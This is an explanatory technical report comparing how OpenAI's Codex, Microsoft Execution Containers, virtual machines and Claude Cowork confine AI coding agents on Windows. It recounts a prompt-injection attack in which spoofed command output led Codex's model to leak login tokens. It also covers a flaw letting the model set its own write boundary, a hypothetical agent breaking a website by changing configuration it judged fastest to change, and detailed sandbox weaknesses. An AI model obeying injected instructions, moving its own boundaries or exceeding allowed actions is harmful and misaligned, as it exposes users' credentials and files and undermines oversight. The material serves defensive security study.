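Hostile code can bypass Chromium's patches inside the renderer just as easily, but the renderer's token still limits what that code can access. Codex's first design had no stronger control to block network access if code bypassed the network settings.

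OpenAI's *Windows Sandbox Security Details* reports that this version passed 37 of OpenAI's own 41 tests and asks Windows users to help with the rest. In one failed test, a sandboxed command bypassed its limits by having a Windows program outside the sandbox open a web address. In another, the sandbox treated two capitalizations of a protected folder's name as different folders, although Windows normally ignores capitalization.

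The commands needed their own user account because, even with administrator rights, no available firewall rule fitted the first design. A rule for a user would have cut off Ana's browser too, since the commands ran as Ana. A rule blocking Python would have blocked it for all her other work, and a rule blocking Codex's own program file would not have affected the tools that Codex started. A rule for particular ports or addresses would have left the others open. Windows also cannot match a firewall rule to a SID on a token's second list, so a rule could not target the synthetic SID.

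### Two accounts and one firewall rule

OpenAI gave up on a sandbox that never needs administrator rights. A separate setup program now asks for them and creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. It then adds firewall rules that block all outgoing connections from the offline account. Codex can give a command network access by running it under the online account, without changing the firewall.

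Commands still get a write-restricted token with the same kinds of SID on its second list, but the token now belongs to one of the sandbox accounts instead of to Ana. This is a considerable improvement, because Microsoft treats a separate account, unlike a restricted token, as a security boundary. An attempt to change letter.txt now fails on the first pass as well as the second, because no entry lets the sandbox account write to it.

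The same separation also limited what commands could read. By default, one Windows user cannot read another's profile folder, which holds documents, settings and often the project itself. The setup program therefore adds entries that let the sandbox accounts read Ana's profile, the Windows folder and the folders for installed programs. This can take a long time, so it runs in the background while Ana starts work. Wiesen describes the list of folders as a best effort. If a command can't read a folder it needs, Ana can grant access for the rest of the session.

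OpenAI thus put the commands behind a strong boundary, then let them read much of what it would have blocked. This read access caused a problem with OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, which gives an error if other users can read its secret keys. After users reported the problem, OpenAI stopped granting access to the keys' folder and a few others in February 2026. The change was meant to stop the errors, but it also kept sandboxed commands from reading some of the most valuable files on a developer's computer.

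In March 2026, OpenAI added support for stricter policies that limit reading to chosen folders. Only the current design can enforce them. The older design blocks commands under such a policy, which is safer than running them with more access than the policy allows.

### Starting a command as another user

The harness runs as Ana, and Windows would not reliably let it start a command with a restricted token for a sandbox account. This fits the kernel rule Forshaw described, because such a token is neither a child nor a sibling of the harness's own token.

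OpenAI solved the problem with an additional program, the command runner. A command now starts in three steps:

1. The harness, running as Ana, logs in to a sandbox account and starts the runner there with that account's ordinary token.
2. The runner makes a write-restricted copy of its own token.
3. The runner starts the command with the restricted token, and any program the command starts inherits the restrictions.

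The harness needs a password to log in to the sandbox account. The setup program creates the sandbox accounts and stores their passwords in an encrypted file. An early version encrypted the passwords as the administrator who had approved the setup, so the harness could not always decrypt them later. OpenAI changed the encryption so that any account on the same computer can decrypt the passwords, and moved the file to a folder that the sandbox accounts cannot read. Keeping the passwords from sandboxed commands now depends on that folder's permissions.

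When the model generates a file edit, the harness starts a copy of Codex under the sandbox account to apply it, so Windows checks file edits against the sandbox's token too.

### How the token compares with Chromium's

The source code OpenAI published in October 2025 shows the token's settings, and Wiesen later described the current token as similar. Chromium creates its renderer's token with the same Windows function, but with almost opposite settings.

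| Setting | Chromium's renderer | Command in Codex's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| User's SID | Ana's, deny-only | A sandbox account's, enabled (Ana's in the first design) |
| Groups | Deny-only, except the logon session | Enabled, apart from administrator groups |
| Privileges | None | Only the one for passing through folders |
| Second list | Null SID | Everyone, logon session and synthetic SID |
| Use of the second list | All access | Writing only |
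| Integrity level | Untrusted | Not lowered, normally medium |

The other restrictions differ as well:

| Restriction | Chromium's renderer | Command in Codex's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Hidden | Private by default |
| Job | One process, with limits on the clipboard and windows | Ends all its processes when the job closes |
| Network | Blocked by the token, and optionally by an AppContainer | Blocked by a firewall rule for the offline account |

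Codex's token is much closer to an ordinary user's, so an unmodified compiler can run in the sandbox and open its files directly. Ordinary file access therefore doesn't go through a broker that an attacker could trick.

The drawback is that hostile code in Codex's sandbox can read most of the disk, start any number of programs and use far more of Windows than it could in a Chromium renderer. OpenAI tested the private desktop partly by starting Notepad in the sandbox. Programs with windows need win32k, a part of the kernel that Chromium spent years closing off to renderers. An attacker who finds a flaw in win32k would face fewer restrictions in Codex's sandbox than in Chromium's.

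The two products have converged most in their desktop setting. The first version of Codex's sandbox ran commands on Ana's own desktop. In March 2026, OpenAI moved them to a private one because sharing a desktop exposed her other programs to interference and fake windows. Four days later, OpenAI turned the private desktop off until it could work with a new way of communicating with the command runner. OpenAI's documentation now lists the private desktop as the default in both designs.

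### What the sandbox costs

Many of the sandbox's drawbacks come from storing the policy in ACLs on the user's disk. Setting the ACLs can be slow in a large workspace, and the entries remain after Codex closes. A change of policy may require Codex to rewrite entries across a folder tree, whereas on macOS it can generate new rules each time it runs a command. The entries can also stop matching the intended policy over time, which is partly why OpenAI made Codex repeat the setup on users' computers in January 2026. The sandbox can also stop working after the user moves a project or changes permissions.

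Using separate accounts caused new problems. The first setup program looked for built-in groups such as Administrators by their English names, so it failed on non-English versions of Windows. OpenAI replaced the names with SIDs, which are the same in every language. The sandbox accounts also could not run programs from the protected folder where Windows installs the Codex app. Codex now copies the command runner to another folder, where those accounts can run it but not change it.

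The most serious difficulty is that the setup requires an administrator. Some companies do not allow programs to create accounts or change firewall rules on their computers. Others allow the setup but prevent the new accounts from logging on in the way Codex needs. If the setup fails, Codex can fall back on the first design, which OpenAI still offers as the "unelevated" sandbox. This design keeps the limits on writing files, but its network settings are only advisory.

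A company with strict rules for its computers may therefore end up with the weaker sandbox. OpenAI recommends that the company's IT department allow the full setup, and considers the fallback useful but not a good long-term choice. The difference is large for confidential files, because a command can read much of the disk in both designs, but only the full setup has a firewall rule to stop hostile code from sending out what it finds.

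Even there, the protection ends when Ana approves network access. Suppose she lets Codex download a package, and the command runs under the online account. The firewall rule does not apply to that account, so any hostile code in the package can read her letter and send it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox and the approval policy as two controls that work together, but one approval can remove the network restriction that the sandbox depends on.

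### Published flaws in Codex

The earliest of these flaws predates the Windows sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) classifies it as improper input validation. Codex could treat a folder named by the model as the place where commands were allowed to write, so the model could move the boundary meant to confine it. The operating system would then have enforced the wrong boundary. According to GitLab's advisory database, version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session.

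In February 2026, researchers at the security company Cymulate reported a flaw in the Windows sandbox itself. *The Pipe That Trusted Everyone* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) traces it to the pipes that carried commands' output from the runner back to the harness. The pipes' ACLs gave the Everyone group full control, and the harness did not check that the program at the other end was its own runner.

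As a result, another user of the same computer could pose as the runner and send the model false output, even without administrator rights. In the researchers' demonstration, the output contained a convincing error message with an instruction, which the model followed by running a command that gave the attacker the victim's OpenAI login tokens. The attacker could use one of those tokens to obtain new ones long after the session had ended.

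The firewall rule did not help, because the tokens went to the other user through a local pipe, not over the network. The pipe was also open to Everyone, so the write passed both checks, as in the fourth row of the table. The attack combined a mistake in the communication between a privileged and a restricted process, as in Operation ForumTroll, with a prompt injection.

OpenAI shipped the fix on 24 April 2026. Only the sandbox user can now connect to the pipes, and the harness checks that the connected program is the runner it started. Kalendarov and colleagues rated the severity 8.5 out of 10. The attack required a second user on the computer, so it mattered most on shared build machines and remote-desktop servers, and much less on personal laptops.

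Contestants in the Pwn2Own hacking contest found two more flaws in Codex, which were reported to OpenAI in June 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex handled the arguments of Git commands. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes how Codex accepted unsafe settings from configuration files. Both flaws let an attacker run code as the current user, but only if the user opened a malicious folder. OpenAI has fixed both.

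The advisories do not name the operating system, so the flaws may not be specific to Windows, but they point to a risk on every system. A harness has to read a project's settings and prepare commands before any sandboxed process exists, and it does this with the user's rights. Giving the commands a more restricted token won't protect against a mistake at that stage.

### The sandbox in late 2026

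OpenAI initially documented the Windows sandbox as experimental and recommended running Codex in a Linux environment or a Docker container for secure isolation. In February 2026, it began to offer the two-account design as the default during setup. It now recommends the native sandbox for most users and suggests the Linux environment mainly for those who need Linux tools or can't get either Windows design to work.

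The product is still changing quickly. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a page that tracks one developer's contributions to Codex, shows that in September OpenAI added Microsoft's Execution Containers as another way to confine commands, along with a setting, off by default, to prefer them. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists changes to how Codex behaves on Windows in version 0.169.0, released on 13 November.

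Five days later, Bolin (2026) wrote in *Inside the Codex sandbox* that developers can also use the sandbox on its own, through a separate command. One example is a server for the Model Context Protocol, the standard many agents use to connect to outside tools. Such a server would normally run with the user's full rights, and confining it limits what an attacker could gain by manipulating it.

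## Microsoft's agent accounts and Execution Containers

OpenAI had to create accounts, firewall rules and ACL entries for Codex because Windows had no suitable ready-made sandbox. Microsoft began to fill this gap with the work announced in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). Its agent workspace gives an agent a Windows account and a session separate from the user's. The account has its own SID, so the ACL on letter.txt does not grant the agent access. The session has its own desktop, so the agent can work in one program while Ana types in another.

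In June 2026, Microsoft previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), open-source software that offers a choice of isolation methods. Session isolation again uses a separate account and session, which take a lot of setup for a command that runs for two seconds. Process isolation is lighter and runs the command in an AppContainer within the user's own session. Microsoft considers process isolation ideal for coding agents, which have to respond quickly. MXC has been generally available since 7 October 2026.

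### One policy for different sandboxes

A developer writes a policy listing what a program may use, and MXC turns it into restrictions the operating system can enforce. The same policy format works on Windows, Linux and macOS, and for several kinds of virtual machine.

The policy lists the folders the program may read, those it may also change and those it may not touch. It also sets access to the network and the user interface, including the clipboard and the ability to open windows. Holmwood found that network and interface access are off unless the policy turns them on.

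Microsoft's release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says that "an agent cannot be its own security authority" and gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent has to change the website's files and may need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs. It might then decide that changing the configuration is the fastest way to finish, and break the site. An MXC policy can make the configuration read-only, so the container blocks the change regardless of what the agent decides.

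MXC keeps the policy out of the confined program's reach, but a harness still has to write that policy and shouldn't let the model supply the limits. Codex had a flaw of this kind in 2025, when the model could specify the folder where commands were allowed to write.

Suppose Ana uses an agent with process isolation, under a policy that lists only her project and the folders that contain her development tools. The table compares this setup with Codex's two-account sandbox. It assumes that MXC enforces the policy as designed and that neither sandbox has network access.

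| Request from a command | Codex's sandbox | MXC process isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Change a file in the project | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change a file in a folder open to Everyone | Allowed | Refused, because the ACL does not admit the container |
| Read letter.txt in Ana's documents | Allowed | Refused |
| Connect to the internet | Refused by a firewall rule | Refused, because the container lacks the capability |

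The third row shows the most important difference. In Codex's sandbox, the letter is at risk as soon as Ana approves a download. Under this MXC policy, a malicious package couldn't read the letter even with full internet access.

That advantage depends on a narrow policy. When Microsoft released the preview, it warned that some policies generated by its development kit were "overly permissive".

### Three ways to limit access to files

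Process isolation on Windows uses an AppContainer, but MXC has three ways of setting it up and enforcing the file rules. Holmwood calls them tiers. In the June source code, MXC checks for them in order and uses the first one available.

| Tier | When MXC uses it | What enforces the file rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windows has a new function for starting sandboxed programs | Windows, which sets up the whole sandbox from the policy |
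| 2 | The function is missing, but this copy of MXC supports tier 2 and Windows has the tool for configuring it | A Windows file broker with a list of permitted folders |
| 3 | Neither of the others is available | Entries that MXC adds to the ACLs on the user's files |

In tier 1, MXC passes the policy to Windows in a single call, and Windows creates the AppContainer and applies the other limits. Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* documents the function and marks it as experimental. The function uses an AppContainer only if the caller requests one, and without one Windows could not enforce the file and network rules. If a policy lists folders but leaves the AppContainer off, the function therefore returns an error instead of starting the program. It does the same if the policy names an unrecognized capability.

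The function also does not let the new program inherit open handles. This rules out leaked handles like the one Skywing used to escape Protected Mode. Microsoft reserves the option to inherit handles for future use, so this protection may not be permanent.

Tier 2 relies on a part of Windows that Holmwood calls the Brokered File System and Microsoft's documentation calls the Bound File System. MXC registers each permitted folder with the broker, which controls the container's file access. This does not change the ACLs on the disk, and MXC can clear all of a container's rules with one command. Tier 1 uses the same file system for its rules. The standard version of MXC in June did not include tier 2, so a computer without the new function went straight to tier 3.

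In tier 3, MXC adds an entry to the ACL of every folder in the policy. The entry names the container's SID and allows the container to read and run files there and, if the policy permits, to change and delete them. MXC has to remove these entries afterwards, so it records each one in a file. If a crash interrupts the removal, MXC can remove the remaining entries the next time it starts. A leftover entry applies only to that container, so it is less risky than the low integrity labels that Gemini CLI leaves on a project.

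Some companies may not want an agent's software to edit ACLs. *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* (2026), a blog post in Chinese, quotes a setting that lets an operator rule out tier 3. With tier 3 ruled out, MXC does not run the program on a computer that supports neither of the other tiers. The setting permits tier 3 by default.

### The container's identity and network access

Windows derives each container's SID from its name. The tier 1 function rejects a name that belongs to an installed Windows app, because the container would otherwise get permissions meant for that app.

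MXC also gives every container a capability called AgenticAppContainer. Each capability has its own SID, and Microsoft recommends using capability SIDs to grant a group of AppContainers access to a group of resources. An ACL could therefore grant access to all MXC containers without listing each one.

The simplest network rule is to omit the container's internet capability. Windows then blocks internet connections from the container, including those from programs that ignore proxy settings. This is stricter than the advisory limits in Codex's first design.

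Allowing some websites and blocking others is harder. Holmwood found code that creates Windows Firewall rules for this and ties them to the container's SID, so they don't affect Ana's browser. OpenAI could not tie firewall rules to Codex's synthetic SID.

The code for network rules existed before Microsoft was prepared to support it. In June, Microsoft listed both blocking outgoing connections and filtering by host as "not yet supported on Windows". InfoQ (2026) considered the lack of working outbound filtering important because attackers who compromise an agent often use the agent to send out data.

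A policy can also name a proxy to decide which sites to allow. In the version Holmwood examined, the Windows proxy worked only for programs that followed the proxy settings. Microsoft's documentation for tier 1 describes a stronger arrangement in which Windows sends all the container's outgoing traffic through the proxy. A developer who relies on a proxy to stop data theft should therefore test it with a program that ignores proxy settings.

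### Limits on windows, and the moment they apply

An AppContainer restricts access to the user interface less than access to files. Yason found, for example, that a tab in Enhanced Protected Mode could take screenshots. MXC adds a job object with up to ten further limits, which can stop the program from reading or replacing the clipboard, using other programs' windows, changing display settings, switching desktops or logging Ana off.

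If a program needs no windows, MXC can also block its access to win32k, as Chromium does for renderers. This removes a large target that Codex's sandbox leaves open. Compilers and test runners are good candidates because they often work entirely through text, but a developer would have to check whether any of them still use win32k, as Chrome's font code did.

When MXC sets up the AppContainer itself, in tiers 2 and 3, it starts the program suspended. At that point the process already has its AppContainer token and any win32k block, but the program has not run any instructions. MXC creates the job and puts the process in it before letting the program run.

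If the program started before its limits were applied, hostile code would have a moment to read the clipboard or start another program outside the job, and applying the limits later would not undo that. An attacker might need many attempts to win this race, but an agent that runs hundreds of commands an hour would provide them. Firefox's content processes were vulnerable at the same stage in 2020.

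MXC also gives the program a fresh set of environment variables, which are settings that a program normally inherits from whatever started it. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. Without this step, a command could inherit Ana's keys from the harness, and file rules wouldn't protect them because the command wouldn't need to open a file. With the tier 1 function, Windows passes on the caller's own variables unless the caller supplies another set.

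### The same policy on different versions of Windows

The same policy can have different effects on two computers. Process isolation requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or later, but even then the tier depends on what each computer's copy of Windows contains. A Windows update that adds the new function could move a computer from tier 3 to tier 1 without any change to MXC or the policy.

In June, MXC could not enforce policy rules on Windows that barred a program from specific folders. By October, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes on the project, tier 1 enforced these rules directly. On other computers, MXC added temporary ACL entries that denied access.

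Two of the job's limits exist only in newer versions of Windows. One stops a program from changing how the user enters text, for example by switching the keyboard language, and the other stops it from generating fake input. On older versions, MXC leaves these limits out because Windows would otherwise reject the whole set. The program then runs with fewer restrictions than the policy specifies, and someone reading only the policy can't tell. An AppContainer's low integrity level partly makes up for the missing limits, because it still stops the program from sending most kinds of window message to Ana's other programs.

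MXC's designers made it fail in some cases and carry on with less protection in others. The tier 1 function fails if it cannot apply the policy's capabilities. But MXC carries on if Windows supports only the older job limits, and it falls back to tier 3 unless the operator has forbidden it.

The safest response for agent developers is to record which tier each computer uses and test every tier they support. They should repeat the tests after each Windows update because the tier 1 function is experimental and Microsoft may change it. A change of tier could be as hard to notice as the 2019 kernel change.

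### Session isolation and shared folders

Session isolation suits agents that run for a long time, start many processes or need a desktop of their own. Microsoft says it protects against fake windows, fake input and leaks between the agent's session and the user's. The first release supports only sessions without an interactive desktop. Holmwood describes how MXC runs a program this way:

1. MXC asks Windows to create an account for the agent.
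2. It shares the folders in the policy with that account.
3. Windows starts a session for the account, and the program runs there.
4. When the work is finished, MXC stops the session and has Windows delete the account.

The new account can't access Ana's profile, her part of the registry or the secrets that Windows encrypts for her, and it can't use her logon token. Because the agent has its own account, Windows can record the agent's actions separately from Ana's, which helps if someone later has to find out who deleted a file.

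Holmwood could not determine what else the account is allowed to do. The part of Windows that creates the account's token was not yet public in June, and MXC's code does not set the token's rights. If the agent gets an ordinary local account, it can use anything open to all users of the computer, including a folder that someone has carelessly opened to Everyone.

The agent cannot open Ana's project until MXC shares the folder. Windows then adds an ACL entry for the agent's account to the folder and applies it to every file and subfolder inside. This suits a project, which the agent needs in full, but sharing the top folder of a drive would extend the agent's access to the entire drive. A comment in MXC's source code calls the effect "catastrophic" for drives and for the main Windows, program and user folders.

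A developer could make this mistake without hostile intent, for example by sharing the whole drive after a build failed because the missing file could have been anywhere. Windows would still check each request correctly, but it would let the agent read Ana's letter because the letter's ACL would now contain an entry that allows it.

In June, MXC's developers added what they called an emergency mitigation for this. It compares each requested folder with a fixed list of dangerous ones and drops any matching request before it reaches Windows. The developers want Windows itself to offer narrower sharing and plan to delete the filter when it does.

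When the filter drops a request, it doesn't report an error. Dropping the request is safer than granting it, but the developer may see only that a build still cannot find its files. The filter also isn't designed to check whether an ordinary folder contains anything private, so if the policy lists Ana's documents folder, the agent gets access to letter.txt and everything else there.

In process isolation, the tier 1 function gives a program access to everything below a folder it is allowed to change, unless that folder is the root of a drive. In that case, the program gets access only to the root folder itself. The same policy line may therefore give different access when a developer moves it from one kind of isolation to the other.

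### What Microsoft promises and what others have tested

Microsoft warned in its June preview that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". According to the developer's notes, Microsoft removed this warning on 6 October, the day before the first stable release, without changing any of the isolation mechanisms. The notes contain no servicing commitment in its place.

Under Microsoft's compatibility commitment, programs written for version 1.0 of the development kit should continue to work with later 1.x versions. This helps developers, but it does not oblige Microsoft to fix an escape.

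It is therefore uncertain whether Microsoft would issue a security update for a flaw in MXC alone. Microsoft last revised its servicing criteria in May 2026, before the preview. The criteria cover the underlying mechanisms more clearly, since they list AppContainers, user accounts and logon sessions as boundaries. If a bug in Windows let a program leave its AppContainer, Microsoft would normally intend to fix it. If MXC misread a policy and shared the wrong folder, Windows would have enforced the AppContainer correctly, and Ana would have much less assurance of a fix under the criteria.

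Little public evidence shows how well MXC works. Holmwood's study is detailed, but its stated aim is to document how Microsoft built the isolation, "not whether it holds". When MXC reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News in October, one commenter claimed to have escaped from it but posted no evidence when asked.

Other commenters doubted the quality of the code. One counted about 350,000 lines, and another replied that at least half were comments or tests. Even half is a lot of code to trust to turn policies into restrictions. Microsoft has invited outside researchers to check the code, and its size gives them a lot to review, though it does not prove that MXC is unsafe.

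The notes still treat MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not as a barrier to a determined attacker. That seems sensible until Microsoft makes a servicing commitment or someone publishes a serious test. In the website example, the guardrail would be enough, because the agent makes a bad decision but does not attack the sandbox.

### Copilot's local sandbox and other adopters

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, adopted process isolation for the command-line version of its Copilot agent. Copilot's local sandbox became generally available on 7 October, the same day as MXC. GitHub's documentation reportedly describes the sandbox as a lighter form of isolation that confines processes and files without a virtual machine.

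Microsoft describes the Copilot sandbox as a limit on the code that the agent generates and runs. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup for coding agents in which the agent itself runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and code can run inside containers. A tool that the developer doesn't put in a container, such as one that reads Ana's mail, keeps its existing rights.

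MXC also lets developers put plugins, tools, the harness or the whole agent in a container. This limits the damage if the harness has a flaw like those Pwn2Own contestants found in Codex. But a program inside an AppContainer can't call the tier 1 function, because Microsoft has not yet worked out the security consequences of one sandbox creating another. An agent running entirely inside an AppContainer therefore can't use that function to give each command its own stricter container.

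Other companies have adopted MXC. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, uses it for two of its main components on Windows. NVIDIA built the Windows version of OpenShell, its software for confining agents that run continuously, on top of MXC. The AI company Nous Research planned to use both MXC and OpenShell for its Hermes Agent. At Microsoft's October event, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that MXC "is going to revolutionize how agents are built and deployed" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*), a prediction in which his company has a commercial interest.

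Employers can impose limits through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers. Microsoft announced that employers would be able to use it to require MXC isolation and set rules for files. Millward reported on 9 October that policies for process containers would arrive "soon", and Nair discussed them for administrators on 20 November in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (2026). The policies apply only to agents that use MXC, so a company that relies on them also has to control which agents its employees install.

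### OpenAI's objection to AppContainers

OpenAI had rejected an AppContainer for Codex because it could not list in advance what the agent's tools would need. MXC still requires such a list, but Microsoft has made the list easier to write and apply.

The development kit includes functions to find the folders of installed tools and the temporary folders. An audit mode, available since October, can run a trusted tool, record what it uses and produce a policy from that record. Tiers 1 and 2 can then apply the policy without the ACL changes that an ordinary AppContainer requires.

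Audit mode switches the sandbox off while it records, so Microsoft warns developers never to use it on untrusted code. The recording also covers only what happened in that run. If a developer later adds a package that needs another folder, the build may fail inside the container.

Some tools will also need more than access to folders. They may read system settings from the registry, for which MXC has a separate capability, or communicate with a program outside the container. A package written for an ordinary user account may not handle denied access well, and its error message may not show that the sandbox caused the failure.

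A developer under pressure could get the build working by adding Ana's whole profile folder to the policy. Commands could then read about as much as they can in Codex's sandbox, and Microsoft's design would lose its main advantage over OpenAI's.

OpenAI's objection is therefore strongest for a general-purpose agent that opens a different project every day, and much weaker for a company that builds the same software with the same tools and can test a policy before relying on it. OpenAI's Wiesen spoke favourably of the newer design in Microsoft's June announcement, and OpenAI added MXC to Codex as an option three months later.

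## Virtual machines for browsers and agents

Chrome's renderers, Codex's commands and programs in MXC's process isolation all use the same Windows kernel as the user's other programs. A virtual machine (VM) gives a confined program a different kernel. The VM behaves like a separate computer, called the guest, and runs on the real one, the host. A hypervisor, such as Microsoft's Hyper-V, is a layer of software that uses processor features to keep the two separate.

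### What a second kernel changes

The Windows kernel enforces every token and ACL on the computer, so hostile code in an ordinary sandbox that exploits a serious kernel flaw can read letter.txt and anything else on the disk. In a VM, the same code calls the guest's kernel, so the flaw gives the attacker control of the guest only. The letter is on the host's disk, and the guest cannot request it unless someone has shared Ana's documents folder.

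The 2019 change to Windows would also have mattered less in a VM. A hijacked process could still have switched to an ordinary token, but that token would have belonged to a user of the guest.

To reach the host, the attacker needs another weakness, such as a flaw in the hypervisor, a flaw in the host software that provides the guest's disk and network, or a mistake in what the host shares with the guest. Microsoft's servicing commitment covers flaws that let a guest break out of Hyper-V, but not a folder the user carelessly shared.

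### Application Guard: Edge in a virtual machine

Microsoft used a VM to confine a browser years before it planned one for agents. Windows Defender Application Guard, later renamed Microsoft Defender Application Guard, opened untrusted websites in a copy of Edge running in a slimmed-down Hyper-V guest. It came to Windows 10 Enterprise with version 1709 in October 2017, when Microsoft (2017) called it "the strongest form of isolation today".

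A company's administrators listed the sites they trusted. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Windows 11 24H2 ditches Defender Application Guard*, Windows compared each address with that list, and Edge opened unlisted addresses in the VM. Neowin's *Microsoft deprecates Microsoft Defender Application Guard for Edge* reports that the user saw a new window and a notice that Application Guard had opened the site in a safe environment.

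If Ana had followed a malicious link in Application Guard, an attacker who took over the page and escaped Edge's sandbox would have reached a small copy of Windows without her documents or other programs. Even a broker flaw like the one in Operation ForumTroll would have left the attacker inside that copy, because the whole browser, including its broker, ran there.

The list of trusted sites was a burden to maintain. A year before the release, Cherry (2016) pointed out in *Edge Application Guard Isolates Untrusted Sites* that the technology relied on organisations to do this. Ordinary work sites would open in the separate window if the list was too short, while too long a list would let hostile pages on trusted sites run outside the VM, much as pages in Internet Explorer's trusted zone ran outside Protected Mode.

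Microsoft announced in December 2023 that it was deprecating Application Guard for Edge and would no longer update it, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft announces deprecation of Defender Application Guard for Edge* (2023). Companies could also use it with Chrome and Firefox through browser extensions, but Microsoft decided not to adapt these to a new extension format and withdrew them after May 2024. Windows 11 version 24H2 and later do not include Application Guard, according to Microsoft's installation guide.

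Microsoft did not explain the decision in its notices. It referred companies to the other security features of Edge for Business and mentioned no attack that broke out of the VM, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the isolation was weak. Perhaps too few companies thought the extra protection was worth the lists and the second window, but that is a guess.

### The choices for agents on Windows

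Several kinds of VM are now available or planned for agents. **Windows Sandbox**, the disposable desktop that OpenAI rejected for Codex, uses the same virtualization technology as Hyper-V, according to Microsoft's *Win32 app isolation*.

MXC can start Windows Sandbox for an agent, though this option was still experimental in June 2026. Holmwood found that MXC gave the guest read-only access to the host's copy of Python and one writable folder for a start-up script and logs. The guest used its own firewall to block all network traffic except to the host. MXC kept the VM running between commands without resetting it, so one script's changes could affect the next.

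**Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL)** runs Linux programs on Windows. Its current version, WSL 2, runs them in a lightweight VM with a separate Linux kernel. By default, WSL 2 also gives these programs access to the user's Windows drives, so an agent running there can read letter.txt despite the separate kernel, unless the user changes that setting.

WSL containers allow narrower access because a developer chooses which Windows folders to share with each one. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 30 September 2026) reports that administrators can also disable the containers or restrict the sources of their software images. endjin's *Trying out WSL Containers* notes that all containers started from the command line share one VM. Two agents in separate containers would then use the same Linux kernel, and a flaw in it could expose one agent's project to the other without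 affecting the host.

**Micro-VMs** leave out most of an ordinary operating system, so a computer can run more of them at once. In June, MXC had two experimental kinds, NanVix and Hyperlight. NanVix starts a minimal system. On Windows, it does this from a saved copy of the system's memory, which avoids a full start-up. Hyperlight runs Python code in a tiny VM and returns the VM to a saved state before each run, so nothing carries over between runs.

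| Design | Access to the user's files | Start-up and resources | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Sandbox | Folders chosen in its configuration | A fresh Windows desktop each time it opens | Part of Windows, except Home; experimental in MXC in June 2026 |
| WSL containers | Shared folders, read-only or writable | One VM for command-line containers, with memory that grows and shrinks | General since September 2026; experimental in MXC in June |
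| Claude Cowork's local VM | Folders the user connects | At least 8 GB of memory and about 20 GB of free disk space recommended | Existing desktop deployments |
| NanVix | Copies of folders | Starts from a memory snapshot on Windows | Experimental in June 2026 |
| Hyperlight | Shared folders, read-only or writable | Returns to a snapshot before each run | Experimental in June 2026 |

A company can also move the agent off the user's computer. In Windows 365 for Agents, which was generally available by June, the agent works on a PC in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says this limits the effects of an attack to a disposable cloud PC. It also puts the agent even further from the user's files and tools.

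### Claude Cowork moves its agent out of the VM

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its users often can't judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic decided against relying on approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the first version, which ran entirely in a Linux VM, using Hyper-V on Windows. The VM had access to the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. Passwords and keys stayed in the host's credential store.

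Anthropic also put in the guest the agent loop, which is the part of the harness that sends requests to the model and acts on its replies. Unlike Codex, Cowork had no program on the host that could start a command with wider access, so neither an injected instruction nor a tired user could get an exception.

That strict design was fragile because Cowork could not show the user what was wrong if the VM failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left only commands and code to run in the guest. It also moved the local tool servers to the host because they had been hard to audit in the VM, VM updates could break them, and some had to work with databases or other programs on the host.

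Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the VM still limits the files and network connections that the agent's code can use. That is a fair description of the code, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the loop on the host also reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages. For these actions, the safety of Ana's letter depends on a permission check in Anthropic's software, not on the hypervisor.

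The VM also requires certain hardware and Windows settings. In a checklist for government customers, Anthropic tells administrators to turn on hardware virtualization and the Windows feature Virtual Machine Platform. Turning on that feature requires administrator rights and a restart. According to Dartmouth's help page *Claude Cowork*, Cowork will not open without this feature. On virtual desktops, which are already VMs, Cowork can run code only if the hosting service allows one VM inside another.

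Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, with a temporary sandbox for each session on Anthropic's servers. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their computers before 6 October 2026 still run locally. A cloud session can request files from the user's computer through the desktop app, but only from folders the user has connected. Cloud sessions don't need a VM on the user's computer, but Anthropic's servers process any file the agent opens.

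### What the host shares with the guest

An agent in a completely isolated VM could not do much for Ana, but an attacker can try to exploit each connection that makes the agent useful.

A shared folder is the most obvious example. If Ana connects her documents folder to Cowork, the agent can read letter.txt without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor or either kernel. Anthropic lets users share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option prevents the agent from deleting files, though it could presumably still overwrite their contents.

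Sharing also requires careful code on the host. A link inside an approved folder can point to a file elsewhere, so Anthropic advises developers to find out where a link leads before checking whether access is allowed.

Holmwood explains that NanVix gives the guest a copy of the user's folders instead of live access, and copies the writable files back after the program exits normally, even if the program reports an error. If the program crashes or runs out of time, the originals remain unchanged. But a malicious program can alter a build script and still exit normally. NanVix then copies the altered script into Ana's project, where it may later run outside the VM.

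In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that on Macs, a flaw in the Linux kernel of Cowork's guest could expose files outside the chosen folder, because the host shared much more than that folder. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* says that Anthropic closed the researchers' report without a direct fix, though the version it released afterwards used the cloud by default. The demonstration did not cover Windows, but it shows that a second kernel offers much less protection if the host has already shared its files with the guest.

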